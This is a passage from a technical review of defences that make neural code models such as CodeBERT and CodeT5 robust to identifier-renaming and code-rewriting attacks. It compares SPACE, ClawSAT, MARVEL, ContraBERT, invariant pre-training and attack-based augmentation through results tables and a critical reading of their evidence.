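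The closest thing to a replication is by Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*. They trained CodeBERT using SPACE's original training settings and tested it on defect detection and clone detection. Their results cover clone detection and attacks on CodeBERT, neither of which the original experiments included.

They also tested two other defences. RoPGen trains a model on programs rewritten in different coding styles. ENBECOME, their own method, leaves the model unchanged. It makes 100 copies of each program it receives, randomly edits the characters of 90% of the identifiers in each copy, and returns the model's most common answer. The last column below is again calculated from the other two.

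| Task | Defence | Clean accuracy | ALERT success rate | Approximate robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | None | 61.86% | 46.80% | 32.9% |
| Defect detection | SPACE | 64.23% | 29.85% | 45.1% |
| Defect detection | RoPGen | 63.40% | 21.47% | 49.8% |
| Defect detection | ENBECOME | 62.15% | 8.74% | 56.7% |
| Clone detection | None | 96.72% | 17.73% | 79.6% |
| Clone detection | SPACE | 97.05% | 10.64% | 86.7% |
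| Clone detection | RoPGen | 97.30% | 3.92% | 93.5% |
| Clone detection | ENBECOME | 96.72% | 1.36% | 95.4% |

In Han and colleagues' experiments, SPACE again improved both accuracy and robustness on both tasks. Clean accuracy on defect detection rose by 2.37 points, less than the original 3.93 but close to the 2.25 that remain when the stronger CodeBERT baseline is used. The result is more credible because Han and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had no reason to favor SPACE. SPACE also lowered the success rate of CODA, an attack that changes a program's structure as well as its names, from 44.39% to 28.64% on defect detection. Training on perturbed identifiers may therefore give some protection against other kinds of changes.

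However, SPACE was the least robust of the three defences. RoPGen was more robust and also raised clean accuracy on both tasks. ENBECOME was by far the most robust, but it took 0.724 seconds to classify a function in defect detection, while the models trained with SPACE and RoPGen took less than 0.02 seconds.

The success rates for defended models are reliable only if the attacker searched for new names against each one. Names chosen to mislead one model often fail against another, even an undefended one. If Han and colleagues found their adversarial programs by attacking the undefended CodeBERT and then reused them on the defended models, all three defences would look stronger than they are. Reusing the programs would not affect the gains in clean accuracy.

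## Can a different training schedule remove the trade-off?

*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) changes when the model trains on worst cases, whereas SPACE changes where the search for them happens. It alternates between ordinary and adversarial programs during fine-tuning. On one Python task, this raised both the clean score and the score under attack by several points. On three other tasks, the clean score rose by about a point or less. An older experiment on the same Python data had also found a large gain, without the pre-training that the new schedule was meant to protect.

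The ClawSAT method combines CLAW, a form of pre-training that includes worst-case programs, with staggered adversarial training (SAT), a schedule for fine-tuning.

### Pre-training with a worst-case variant

CLAW is a kind of contrastive pre-training, which teaches a network to give equivalent programs similar vectors and different programs dissimilar ones. It needs no labels. ContraCode, the existing method that Jia and colleagues use as their main baseline, makes the equivalent programs by random transformation. CLAW keeps the random variant and adds an adversarial one:

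$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; P, P_{\text{rand}})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; P_{\text{rand}}, P_{\text{adv}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{P'} \ell(\theta; P, P')$$

The objective has two levels. At the lower level, the network's weights $\theta$ stay fixed while a search looks for the variant $P'$ that is hardest to match to the original program $P$. At the upper level, the variants stay fixed while training adjusts the weights. The first term of the upper-level objective pulls the vectors of the original and the random variant together, as ContraCode does. The second pulls the random and adversarial variants together. The upper level never pairs the original with the adversarial variant, so the random variant links them. The algorithm alternates between the two levels for every batch.

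For a program with vector $z_i$ and a variant with vector $z_j$, the loss $\ell$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/t)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/t)},$$

averaged over both directions. Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, $t$ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over everything else in the batch. Suppose that $t$ is 0.1 and that two unrelated programs have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to the original. A variant with similarity 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.003. If the search finds a variant with similarity 0.4, the loss rises to 0.35, so the hard variant has much more influence on the weights.

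The "worst" variants here are those whose vectors are far from the original's, whether or not any later task depends on the difference. The search has no labels, so it can't look for variants that cause mistakes on a task, as adversarial training does.

To build a variant, the software picks a random location in the program, called a site. It can rename a variable, parameter or object field there, replace a true/false value, or insert a print statement or dead code. For the random variant, it draws the new token at random, and for the adversarial one, it uses a gradient to choose it, much as DAMP does.

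Jia and colleagues tested what CLAW adds by freezing the pre-trained encoder and training only the part of the network that produces the answer. On Python summarisation, CLAW's F1 under attack was 19.05, which they report as 4.38% higher than ContraCode's, presumably meaning 4.38 points. They also took 100 test programs and found the training program with the closest vector to each, before and after an attack. The closest program stayed the same for 68 test programs with CLAW and 57 with ContraCode. Both results favour CLAW, though 100 programs is a small sample for an 11-point difference.

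### Staggered adversarial training

With a frozen encoder, clean F1 on Python was only 25.45, so in practice the whole network has to be fine-tuned. Jia and colleagues argue that this can overwrite what pre-training taught the encoder, especially if fine-tuning aims only at accuracy or only at robustness. SAT is their compromise. In each epoch, it does the following:

1. Train the model on every batch of ordinary programs.
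2. If the epoch's number is a multiple of $\tau$, go through the batches again. For each one, attack the current model, then train it on the adversarial programs that result.

ClawSAT fine-tunes for ten epochs and runs an adversarial pass every $\tau$ epochs. It uses $\tau = 1$, so each epoch has one clean pass and one adversarial pass. With $\tau = 2$ there would be five adversarial passes in total, and with $\tau = 10$ only one.

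In SAT's published algorithm, the adversarial pass attacks every batch, so at $\tau = 1$ SAT generates as many adversarial programs per epoch as a method that attacks each batch once. The difference is that SAT also makes a separate pass over clean programs. Jia and colleagues nonetheless describe SAT as attacking less often than ordinary adversarial training, which generates adversarial programs at every batch.

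### Results on four tasks

The table gives clean F1, then F1 under attack. Both cover the whole test set, so F1 under attack can be compared between models without correcting for clean F1. Each figure is an average over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.35, which is an advantage over SPACE's single runs.

| Training | Python summarisation | Java summarisation | Python completion | Java clone detection |
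|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, ordinary | 33.33 / 26.16 | 38.42 / 29.89 | 56.72 / 53.89 | 67.20 / 64.35 |
| No pre-training, adversarial | 33.03 / 32.20 | 37.81 / 34.86 | 55.40 / 55.34 | 66.12 / 65.84 |
| ContraCode, ordinary | 36.28 / 28.97 | 41.37 / 33.01 | 57.70 / 54.83 | 69.25 / 68.86 |
| ContraCode, SAT | 41.01 / 39.80 | 41.27 / 38.14 | 58.04 / 57.01 | 69.47 / 69.08 |
| CLAW, ordinary | 36.57 / 29.97 | 41.23 / 33.53 | 57.65 / 54.75 | 69.63 / 68.95 |
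| CLAW, adversarial | 32.97 / 32.65 | 38.86 / 36.10 | 57.44 / 57.12 | 69.40 / 69.00 |
| CLAW, SAT (ClawSAT) | 42.12 / 40.70 | 41.77 / 38.80 | 58.80 / 57.21 | 69.73 / 69.25 |

ClawSAT has the highest score in every column, on both clean and attacked programs. On Python summarisation, it beats ContraCode with ordinary fine-tuning by 5.8 points on clean programs and 11.7 under attack. The CLAW model with ordinary adversarial training reaches only 32.65 under attack, 3.7 points above the same ContraCode baseline. Its clean score is 9 points below ClawSAT's.

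The results are quite different on the other tasks. On clean inputs, ClawSAT's gains over ContraCode are 0.4 points on Java summarisation, 1.1 on completion and 0.5 on clone detection. Under attack, they are 5.8, 2.4 and 0.4 points. ClawSAT still improves both measures, and variation between runs doesn't easily explain the gains. However, only one dataset supports a claim that it removes the trade-off by a wide margin.

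Some of the percentages in the text of *CLAWSAT* don't match these results. Jia and colleagues report that ClawSAT improves on ContraCode in Python summarisation by nearly 8% for accuracy and 14.7% for robustness. In the table, the gains are 5.8 and 11.7 points, or 16% and 40% in relative terms. The reported figures are closer to the gaps between ClawSAT and the model without pre-training, which are 8.8 and 14.5 points.

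All of these results come from LSTMs with a two-layer encoder. Jia and colleagues did not test CodeBERT, reasoning that ContraCode had already outperformed BERT-based models. However, they repeated Python summarisation with a transformer, the type of network CodeBERT uses, with six encoder and six decoder layers.

| Training of the transformer | Clean F1 | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, ordinary | 32.60 | 30.09 |
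| ContraCode, ordinary | 34.93 | 32.86 |
| CLAW, ordinary | 35.37 | 32.31 |
| CLAW, adversarial | 34.23 | 33.34 |
| ClawSAT | 36.39 | 35.53 |

ClawSAT again comes first on both measures. It leads ContraCode by 1.5 points on clean programs and 2.7 under attack, about a quarter of its lead with LSTMs. These modest gains are a better guide than the LSTM results to what the method might do for CodeBERT.

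The attack is also mild, because it changes only one site per program. Allowing it to change up to five sites lowered ContraCode's F1 on Python summarisation from 28.97 to 25.14 and ClawSAT's from 40.70 to 38.10, so ClawSAT's lead grew slightly. Even with five changes chosen by gradient, this attack is a weaker test than the five-step attack from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which cut one ordinary Java model's F1 from 32.3 to 9.8.

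### Most of the Python gain comes from fine-tuning

SAT also works without CLAW. On Python summarisation, it raised ContraCode's scores from 36.28 to 41.01 on clean programs and from 28.97 to 39.80 under attack. Replacing ContraCode's pre-training with CLAW then added only 1.1 points on clean programs and 0.9 under attack. The schedule therefore accounts for about 80% of ClawSAT's gain over ContraCode on clean programs in this task, and more than 90% of its gain under attack.

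On Java summarisation, SAT alone raised ContraCode's score under attack by 5.1 points and lowered its clean score by only 0.1. On completion, CLAW contributed 0.8 points of the 1.1-point clean gain, more than SAT did.

It is harder to say how much better SAT is than ordinary adversarial training, because Jia and colleagues report two sets of F1 scores for ContraCode with adversarial training on Python summarisation. One table has 32.80 on clean data and 32.39 under attack, and another has 35.88 and 31.29. The clean scores differ by about three points, far more than the variation between runs. Adversarial training lowers ContraCode's clean F1 by 3.5 points according to the first table but only 0.4 according to the second, which would leave hardly any trade-off for SAT to remove.

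### Does adversarial training overwrite pre-training?

Jia and colleagues say SAT succeeds because it preserves what the encoder learned in pre-training. As evidence, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the encoder's weights, using the square root of the summed squared changes.

| Fine-tuning | Starting from CLAW | Starting from ContraCode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 208.0 | 218.1 |
| SAT | 232.6 | 242.7 |
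| Adversarial | 323.4 | 345.4 |

Adversarial training moved CLAW's weights 55% further than ordinary fine-tuning did, while SAT moved them only 12% further. This fits the explanation, and so do some of the scores. On Python summarisation with ordinary fine-tuning, CLAW improves clean F1 by 3.2 points over no pre-training. With adversarial training, it gives no improvement (32.97 against 33.03). On Java summarisation, the gain falls from 2.8 points to 1.1.

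The pattern reverses on the other two tasks. Under adversarial training, CLAW's benefit on clean data grows from 0.9 to 2.0 points on completion and from 2.4 to 3.3 points on clone detection. So if adversarial training overwrites useful features, it does so only on some tasks.

The weight distances also can't explain why SAT beats ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning stays closest to the pre-trained weights, yet its clean score on Python summarisation is 5.6 points lower than SAT's. Staying close to those weights may still help SAT avoid a drop in clean score.

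If SAT preserved the robustness that CLAW adds in pre-training, CLAW's lead over ContraCode under attack should be larger with SAT than with ordinary fine-tuning. In the published scores for Python summarisation, the lead is slightly smaller with SAT, at 0.9 points compared with 1.0.

A more direct way to limit overwriting is to update fewer weights. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, which is not specific to code, observes that adversarial training of all the weights can cause overfitting and more errors on clean data. CLAT therefore fine-tunes only the layers that matter most for robustness. Freezing parts of a code model's encoder during the adversarial pass would test whether updating all the weights causes the same problems there.

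### Mixing, extra updates or timing?

The obvious control for the overwriting explanation is to apply SAT to a network that has not been pre-trained. Jia and colleagues don't report this, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues had done something close to it two years earlier. They trained a similar LSTM from scratch on the same Python collection, py150, using their mixed losses and infrequent attacks.

| Experiment on py150 | Pre-training | Ordinary training | Training with attacks |
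|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, mixed losses | None | 34.3 / 22.0 | 41.8 / 37.1 |
| Jia and colleagues, adversarial training | None | 33.33 / 26.16 | 33.03 / 32.20 |
| Jia and colleagues, SAT | ContraCode | 36.28 / 28.97 | 41.01 / 39.80 |

A model trained with the mixed losses and no pre-training reached a clean F1 of 41.8, almost as high as ClawSAT's 42.12. The scores under attack aren't comparable because the attacks differ, and the samples of training programs also differ. The two groups probably used the same task, although Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as predicting a method's name and Jia and colleagues as generating an English description. Jia and colleagues built on the earlier group's code, and the two groups' ordinary models score within a point of each other on clean programs.

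This is strong evidence that the large Python gain doesn't depend on preserving pre-trained features. Jia and colleagues say that their adversarial training baseline follows the setup in the revised version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, but it lowered clean F1 slightly, whereas the original raised it by 7.5 points. The most likely reason is that their version left out the clean loss or gave it less weight. If so, much of SAT's advantage over adversarial training would come from putting clean programs back into training.

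The Python gain seems to need difficult programs as well as clean ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried plain data augmentation, which adds the loss on a randomly transformed copy of each program to the loss on the original. Clean F1 on py150 was then 33.7, slightly below the score from ordinary training.

Extra updates are another possible cause. At $\tau = 1$, SAT makes twice as many passes over the data as ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of epochs. The extra passes use only adversarial programs, so SAT gets no more clean training than ordinary fine-tuning does. Running ordinary fine-tuning for longer would probably not have closed the gap, because Jia and colleagues report that ten epochs were enough for practical convergence. The comparison with adversarial training is less certain, because the instructions published with their code specify 5 epochs of adversarial training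 on py150 and 10 of ordinary training, whereas their paper reports 10 epochs for every method. If adversarial training ran for only 5 epochs, SAT made four times as many passes. This difference could matter, because *Security of Language Models for Code* describes a comparison of adversarial training methods on two older code models in which longer training improved robustness.

The method is named for the timing of its attacks, and the evidence that timing explains its results is a sweep over $\tau$. Jia and colleagues varied $\tau$ from less than 1, which means an attack at every batch, to 10. On all four tasks, a schedule based on whole epochs gave the best balance between accuracy and robustness, and $\tau = 1$ gave higher clean and attacked F1 than attacking at every batch.

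However, changing $\tau$ changes the mixture as well as the timing. Half of the passes are adversarial at $\tau = 1$, a third at $\tau = 2$ and one in eleven at $\tau = 10$. An experiment to isolate timing would keep the numbers of clean and adversarial updates equal and compare alternating the two kinds of batch with running them in separate passes. Until someone runs that experiment, the simplest explanation is that SAT works because it trains on clean and adversarial programs in equal amounts.

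Another of their experiments suggests that the clean gain and the robustness gain have partly separate causes. When the adversarial programs in fine-tuning contained only insertions, such as dead code, ClawSAT's clean F1 on Python summarisation was still 41.39, but its F1 under attack fell from 40.70 to 34.91. With only replacements, such as renamed variables, clean F1 was 42.66 and F1 under attack was 40.54. Training on either kind of change helps on clean programs, but robustness to the attack depends mostly on training on replacements.

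### Dividing the work between two models

Clean and adversarial training can also happen in parallel. MARVEL, a mutual-learning framework from Wang and colleagues, pairs a clean copy of the model with a noisy one. It adds random noise to the identifier embeddings, with more noise for identifiers that receive more of the model's attention, and then uses gradient steps to make the noise more harmful. As in SPACE, every occurrence of an identifier gets the same noise.

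The copies influence each other through their losses:

$$L_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{noisy}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{noisy}}), \qquad L_{\text{clean}} = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{noisy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $C$ is the usual loss on the correct labels, and KL measures how much the two copies' predicted probabilities $p$ differ. If the clean copy gives "vulnerable" a 90% probability and the noisy copy gives it 60%, the KL term for the noisy copy is about 0.23. The term is zero when the copies agree. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.3. After this stage, both copies stay fixed while a new classifier learns to combine their final vectors.

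Wang and colleagues compared MARVEL with ordinary adversarial training of a single model on authorship attribution. They also tried giving both copies clean programs, or both noisy ones. Each pair of figures below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ALERT, calculated from the attack's success rate. UniXcoder is another pre-trained code model.

| Training | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
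|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% / 50.8% | 77.3% / 29.5% | 86.4% / 47.0% |
| Adversarial, one model | 78.8% / 63.0% | 68.9% / 41.1% | 79.5% / 28.0% |
| Two models, both clean | 80.3% / 47.2% | 82.6% / 25.0% | 87.1% / 12.4% |
| Two models, both noisy | 77.3% / 71.4% | 72.0% / 43.9% | 80.3% / 70.5% |
| MARVEL | 82.6% / 75.0% | 80.3% / 57.4% | 86.4% / 76.4% |
| MARVEL's clean copy alone | 82.6% / 69.7% | 82.6% / 40.9% | 87.1% / 65.9% |

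Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy for all three models, and for UniXcoder it also lowered robust accuracy. MARVEL did better on both measures every time. Clean accuracy fell whenever both copies trained on noise, so training on clean programs again seems to matter for clean accuracy.

The last row, which shows the clean copy on its own, may be the most useful result, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a weaker variant. The clean copy never received a noisy program and learned about noise only from the other copy's predictions. It still beat ordinary training on both measures for all three models, and it needs no second network after training.

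The test set has only 132 programs, however, so each program accounts for 0.76 points of accuracy. The clean copy's advantage over ordinary training is one program each for CodeBERT and UniXcoder and seven for GraphCodeBERT. The robustness gains are much larger, but MARVEL's may come partly from the noise it keeps adding to one copy's input after training. ALERT relies on small changes in the model's confidence, which random noise could hide.

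MARVEL's results for clean accuracy are worse on larger datasets. Across all five datasets and three models, it raised clean accuracy in six of 15 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in eight. Accuracy fell for every model on two large collections of programs sorted by the problem they solve. For CodeBERT on the Python collection, it dropped from 97.93% to 96.79% on 48,000 test programs, a sample too large for chance to explain the loss. The average attack success rate roughly halved for all three models, for example from 58.9% to 30.2% for CodeBERT.

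In these experiments, SPACE raised clean accuracy in ten of the 15 cases, but it also raised the average attack success rate, from 58.9% to 60.2% for CodeBERT, from 63.7% to 65.6% for GraphCodeBERT and from 55.8% to 62.8% for UniXcoder. On the Devign functions, SPACE increased ALERT's success against CodeBERT from 58.70% to 61.58%, whereas Han and colleagues found a fall from 46.80% to 29.85%. Wang and colleagues had to adapt SPACE to most of their datasets and acknowledge this as a possible source of error. But SPACE's original settings were available for Devign, so the conflicting results there make its robustness gains less certain than the two favourable sets of results suggest.

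MARVEL takes about four times as long to train and run as ordinary fine-tuning, and uses about twice the memory. It also still has an internal trade-off. When Wang and colleagues increased $\alpha$, so that the copies learned more from each other and less from the labels, the combined model became more robust but less accurate.

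## Is a worst-case search needed, or do transformed programs suffice?

Transformed programs can improve a code model even when nobody searches for the worst ones. Researchers have added random rewrites to the fine-tuning data, added programs on which an attack had already succeeded, and continued pre-training until equivalent programs had similar vectors. Continued pre-training has the best evidence of raising both clean and robust scores, but its tests used fixed or random rewrites, not an attacker who searches for each model's weak points.

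### Random rewrites in fine-tuning

When Li, Wu and Zhao added three transformed copies of each training program, GraphCodeBERT's robustness to ALERT barely changed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, report much larger gains on a milder test. Although they call their method adversarial training, it augments the training data with randomly altered copies and doesn't search for the worst ones.

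They altered programs in four ways. One replaces the function's name with a random word, and another deletes a random branch of the syntax tree. The other two keep all the tokens but reorder them to follow a depth-first or breadth-first walk through the tree. Only the renaming preserves the program's behavior.

The table shows results for CodeT5, one of the four models they tested. Each cell gives the score on altered programs before and after training on that kind of change.

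| Change | Java–C# translation (BLEU) | Summarisation (BLEU) | Defect detection (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.95 | 19.55 | 65.78 |
| Function renamed | 78.08 → 82.12 | 14.84 → 18.00 | 64.34 → 63.55 |
| Branch deleted | 47.69 → 66.07 | 18.69 → 18.66 | 62.77 → 63.07 |
| Depth-first order | 8.70 → 46.94 | 8.90 → 17.88 | 56.88 → 54.80 |
| Breadth-first order | 11.94 → 34.94 | 10.19 → 15.68 | 57.39 → 60.51 |

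Random training examples restored much of the lost performance in translation and summarisation, but made little consistent difference to defect detection. They can also reduce performance, as when training on depth-first programs lowered UniXcoder's F1 for clone detection on such programs from 82.10 to 65.28.

CodeT5 translated depth-first programs better after training on breadth-first ones (67.55) than after training on depth-first ones (46.94). This is hard to explain, so differences between training runs may be large. The main results also omit clean scores after training, so they don't show whether the recovery came with a loss of accuracy.

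### ContraBERT

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ContraBERT*, used transformed programs in pre-training. They continued pre-training CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT on functions and their English comments, using nine kinds of alteration. Five change the code: renaming the function, renaming variables, inserting dead code, swapping independent statements and deleting a random line. Four change the comment, for example by translating it into German and back.

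ContraBERT combines the hidden-token exercise with a contrastive loss that pairs each function with a randomly chosen variant of itself. Liu and colleagues also ran a control in which the models were trained on the same transformed data with only the hidden-token exercise. The clone detection task is to find other solutions to the same programming problem in the POJ104 dataset. The score, MAP@R, is 100 if all of those solutions rank above everything else.

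| Extra pre-training | Clones, CodeBERT | Clones, GraphCodeBERT | Defects, CodeBERT | Defects, GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.29 | 85.16 | 62.08 | 62.85 |
| Hidden tokens on transformed data | 86.34 | 87.60 | 62.41 | 62.26 |
| Contrastive loss alone | 81.44 | 85.63 | 62.22 | 58.82 |
| Both (ContraBERT) | 90.46 | 90.06 | 64.17 | 63.32 |

The transformed data alone raised the clone scores by about two points, and the contrastive loss added another two to four. The contrastive loss on its own was often harmful. It cut CodeBERT's BLEU score for translating Java to C# from 79.92 to 51.99, probably because it doesn't teach a model to predict individual tokens. The gains in defect detection are small enough that they could be due to chance.

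To test robustness, Liu and colleagues took the POJ104 programs that each model got right without fine-tuning and randomly renamed up to eight variables in each program. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were still right on about 40% of them, compared with 65% for both versions of ContraBERT.

This protection depended on including variable renaming in pre-training. When pre-trained with all nine alterations, the version built on CodeBERT was correct on 87% of the 12,000 test programs before renaming and 57% after it. When pre-trained with only the other eight, it was correct on 72% before renaming and 21% after.

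Deleting a random line can change what a program does, but it seems to have helped slightly. Accuracy after renaming was 57% with it and 54% without it, although clean accuracy was about a point higher without it. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also cites research in which small random edits helped training without fully preserving a program's behaviour. But the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) warns that more varied rewrites are more likely to corrupt a program's meaning, which can make a model worse on ordinary code.

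### Invariant pre-training

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, use only code, without comments, and only rewrites meant to preserve behaviour.

| Rewrite | Languages |
|---|---|
| Give every variable a random new name | Java, C/C++, Python |
| `while (p) {B}` becomes `for (; p;) {B}` | Java, C/C++ |
| `for (init; p; inc) {B}` becomes `init; while (p) {B; inc}` | Java, C/C++ |
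| `x++` becomes `x += 1` | Java, C/C++ |
| `x += 1` becomes `x = x + 1` | Java, C/C++, Python |
| `if (p) {A} else {B}` becomes `if (!p) {B} else {A}` | Java, C/C++, Python |

Some rewrites need checks to ensure that they preserve the program's behavior. A `for` loop that contains `continue` can't become a `while` loop in this way, because `continue` would skip the increment. The software checks for this, but it can't guarantee that the fifth rewrite preserves behavior in Python. If `x` is a list, `x += y` changes the existing list, while `x = x + y` creates a new one, and any other variables that refer to the old list still hold its original contents.

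For a program $X$ and its variant $X'$, the training objective is

$$\frac{L_{\text{MLM}}(X) + L_{\text{MLM}}(X')}{2} + \alpha L_{\text{con}}.$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the hidden-token loss, $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss, and the weight $\alpha$ is 1. Some variants are exact copies of the original with different tokens hidden. The model trains on these easy pairs alongside hard ones, such as a function and a copy with every variable renamed.

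### Why pairwise contrast can push equivalent programs apart

In a pairwise contrastive loss, such as the one CLAW uses, each program has one partner, and everything else in the batch counts as different. This mislabels equivalent programs when a batch contains several versions of one function. Suppose the `total` function appears twice, once paired with a renamed version and once with a `while`-loop version. For the first copy, the loss treats the `while`-loop version, and even the second copy of `total`, as different programs.

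Let $q_j$ be program $j$'s share of the denominator in CLAW's loss, and let $t$ again be the temperature. The pairwise loss is then $-\log q_p$ for the partner $p$. Its slope with respect to each similarity is $(q_p - 1)/t$ for the partner and $q_j/t$ for every other program. The partner's slope is negative and the others are positive, so training pulls the partner closer and pushes the other programs away.

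If the model already gives all four versions of `total` the same vector, and the unrelated programs are far away, each of the other three versions has a share of about ⅓. Ignoring the factor $1/t$, the slope is then $-⅔$ for the partner and $+⅓$ for each of the other two. Training would therefore push apart versions that were already correctly grouped.

He and colleagues instead average $-\log q_p$ over all versions of the same function. The software matches these versions using an identifier computed from the original source. With three versions, the slope for each is $(q_j - ⅓)/t$. This is zero when all three shares are ⅓, so the loss leaves the correct grouping unchanged.

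The correction matters only if versions of the same function often share a batch, which He and colleagues say they do. But with 400,000 functions, four versions of each and random batches of 256 pairs, two pairs from the same function would appear together in only about one batch in 16. The correction would have little effect unless the training data kept related versions together. He and colleagues didn't compare their loss with a pairwise one, so its benefit is unproven.

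### Results on four encoders

He and colleagues applied the method to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and the two versions of ContraBERT. In pre-training, they rewrote only Java and Python programs. They then fine-tuned the models on POJ104, which contains C and C++ programs, and on three collections from the CodeNet dataset. For the robustness test, they applied all six rewrites in sequence to each test program. Pre-training had included each kind of rewrite, but never in combination.

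The table gives each encoder's clone detection score without and then with invariant pre-training.

| Test programs | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | ContraBERT (CodeBERT) | ContraBERT (GraphCodeBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250, original | 77.28 → 82.44 | 82.15 → 84.41 | 82.19 → 82.63 | 83.47 → 84.53 |
| Java250, rewritten | 51.16 → 59.27 | 53.52 → 62.30 | 49.64 → 60.68 | 53.79 → 62.24 |
| Python800, original | 83.71 → 85.63 | 86.06 → 86.73 | 85.60 → 86.16 | 85.97 → 86.34 |
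| Python800, rewritten | 62.17 → 70.55 | 65.89 → 73.91 | 63.41 → 74.34 | 65.98 → 74.60 |
| C++1400, original | 56.21 → 57.80 | 58.76 → 59.23 | 57.65 → 58.09 | 59.15 → 59.23 |
| C++1400, rewritten | 25.59 → 31.43 | 30.26 → 33.68 | 27.09 → 32.07 | 29.11 → 33.10 |
| POJ104, original | 85.47 → 88.81 | 84.09 → 90.66 | 89.58 → 89.28 | 90.80 → 91.25 |
| POJ104, rewritten | 55.96 → 62.03 | 58.63 → 67.32 | 62.76 → 63.53 | 64.20 → 68.63 |

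Scores on rewritten programs rose in all 16 comparisons, by a median of 8.07 points. In the second task, classifying programs by the problem they solve, scores on rewritten programs again rose in all 16, by a median of 3.56 points. The classification gains ranged from 0.63 points for GraphCodeBERT on POJ104 to 19.16 for CodeBERT on Python800, a gain that He and colleagues treat as an outlier.

Clean scores rose in 30 of the 32 comparisons across both tasks. The two exceptions were small drops on POJ104, from 89.58 to 89.28 for the CodeBERT version of ContraBERT in clone detection and from 98.68% to 98.54% for GraphCodeBERT in classification. However, only seven of the gains exceeded one point, all in clone detection. He and colleagues ran each configuration once and advise caution about differences of a point or less. The results are therefore good evidence that the method doesn't lower clean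 accuracy much, but weaker evidence that it generally raises it.

Invariant pre-training leaves most of the performance loss from rewriting programs in place. It recovered a median of 29.6% of the loss in clone detection and 8.7% in classification. On POJ104, for example, the rewrites cut CodeBERT's classification accuracy from 98.51% to 50.97%, and invariant pre-training raised it only to 53.67%.

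The same experiments independently test ContraBERT after fine-tuning, with weaker results than the original ones. In clone detection, ContraBERT clearly improved scores on rewritten programs only for POJ104, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had tested robustness. On rewritten Java250 programs, the version built on CodeBERT scored lower than CodeBERT itself (49.64 against 51.16), even though it scored almost five points higher on the unmodified programs.

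### How much does the contrastive loss add?

He and colleagues also trained CodeBERT on the original and transformed code without the contrastive loss. Its clean score on POJ104 fell from 85.47 to 83.87, whereas the full method raised it to 88.81. Without the contrastive loss, the clean score also fell slightly on C++1400, from 56.21 to 56.05, but rose on Python800, from 83.71 to 84.55. In a similar control by Liu and colleagues, CodeBERT's clean score on POJ104 rose by two points, so training on transformed code alone doesn't have a predictable effect on clean accuracy.

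For robustness, the transformed code did more by itself. These are clone detection scores on rewritten programs:

| Training | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 51.16 | 62.17 | 25.59 | 55.96 |
| Transformed code, no contrastive loss | 56.12 | 68.27 | 28.47 | 57.51 |
| Full method | 59.27 | 70.55 | 31.43 | 62.03 |

He and colleagues call the contrastive loss the main source of the gains. The clean scores support this better than the robustness scores do, because just over half of the total robustness gain appears without that loss. The study didn't include a control on untransformed code, so some of that half may come simply from more pre-training on Java and Python.

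### Training on examples that an attack found

An attack can supply harder training examples than random rewriting does. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called Strike. Strike uses a large language model to insert dead code, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder statements, and keeps the edits that most reduce the target model's performance. It then renames identifiers, choosing the most damaging name at each step.

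They split each task's test set in half, attacked the programs in one half and added the resulting programs to the original training data. If an attack failed on a program, they used the attack's most damaging attempt. This takes less computation than full adversarial training because they don't rerun the attack as the model changes.

The table compares Strike with ALERT and CODA on vulnerability detection. The columns after the clean scores show accuracy on programs that each attack had successfully altered, taken from the other half of the test set. Each cell gives CodeGPT's accuracy, then CodeT5's.

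| Source of added examples | Clean | Strike's programs | CODA's programs | ALERT's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.23% / 63.62% | – | – | – |
| Strike | 64.28% / 63.87% | 72.08% / 68.83% | 62.84% / 60.68% | 68.93% / 65.70% |
| CODA | 63.34% / 63.32% | 62.17% / 45.82% | 58.90% / 53.31% | 67.73% / 48.12% |
| ALERT | 63.26% / 63.17% | 58.50% / 46.62% | 52.98% / 40.81% | 58.08% / 58.85% |

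Training on Strike's examples gave the best results against all three attacks, including on the programs that ALERT and CODA had altered. Clean accuracy fell by about a point for CodeGPT and rose slightly for CodeT5, but in clone detection it rose for both, from 96.52% to 97.62% for CodeGPT and from 96.85% to 97.25% for CodeT5. These changes are approximate, because the models may have been tested on different halves of the test set before and after training. The added examples also come from programs that the original models never trained on, which could itself improve the results.

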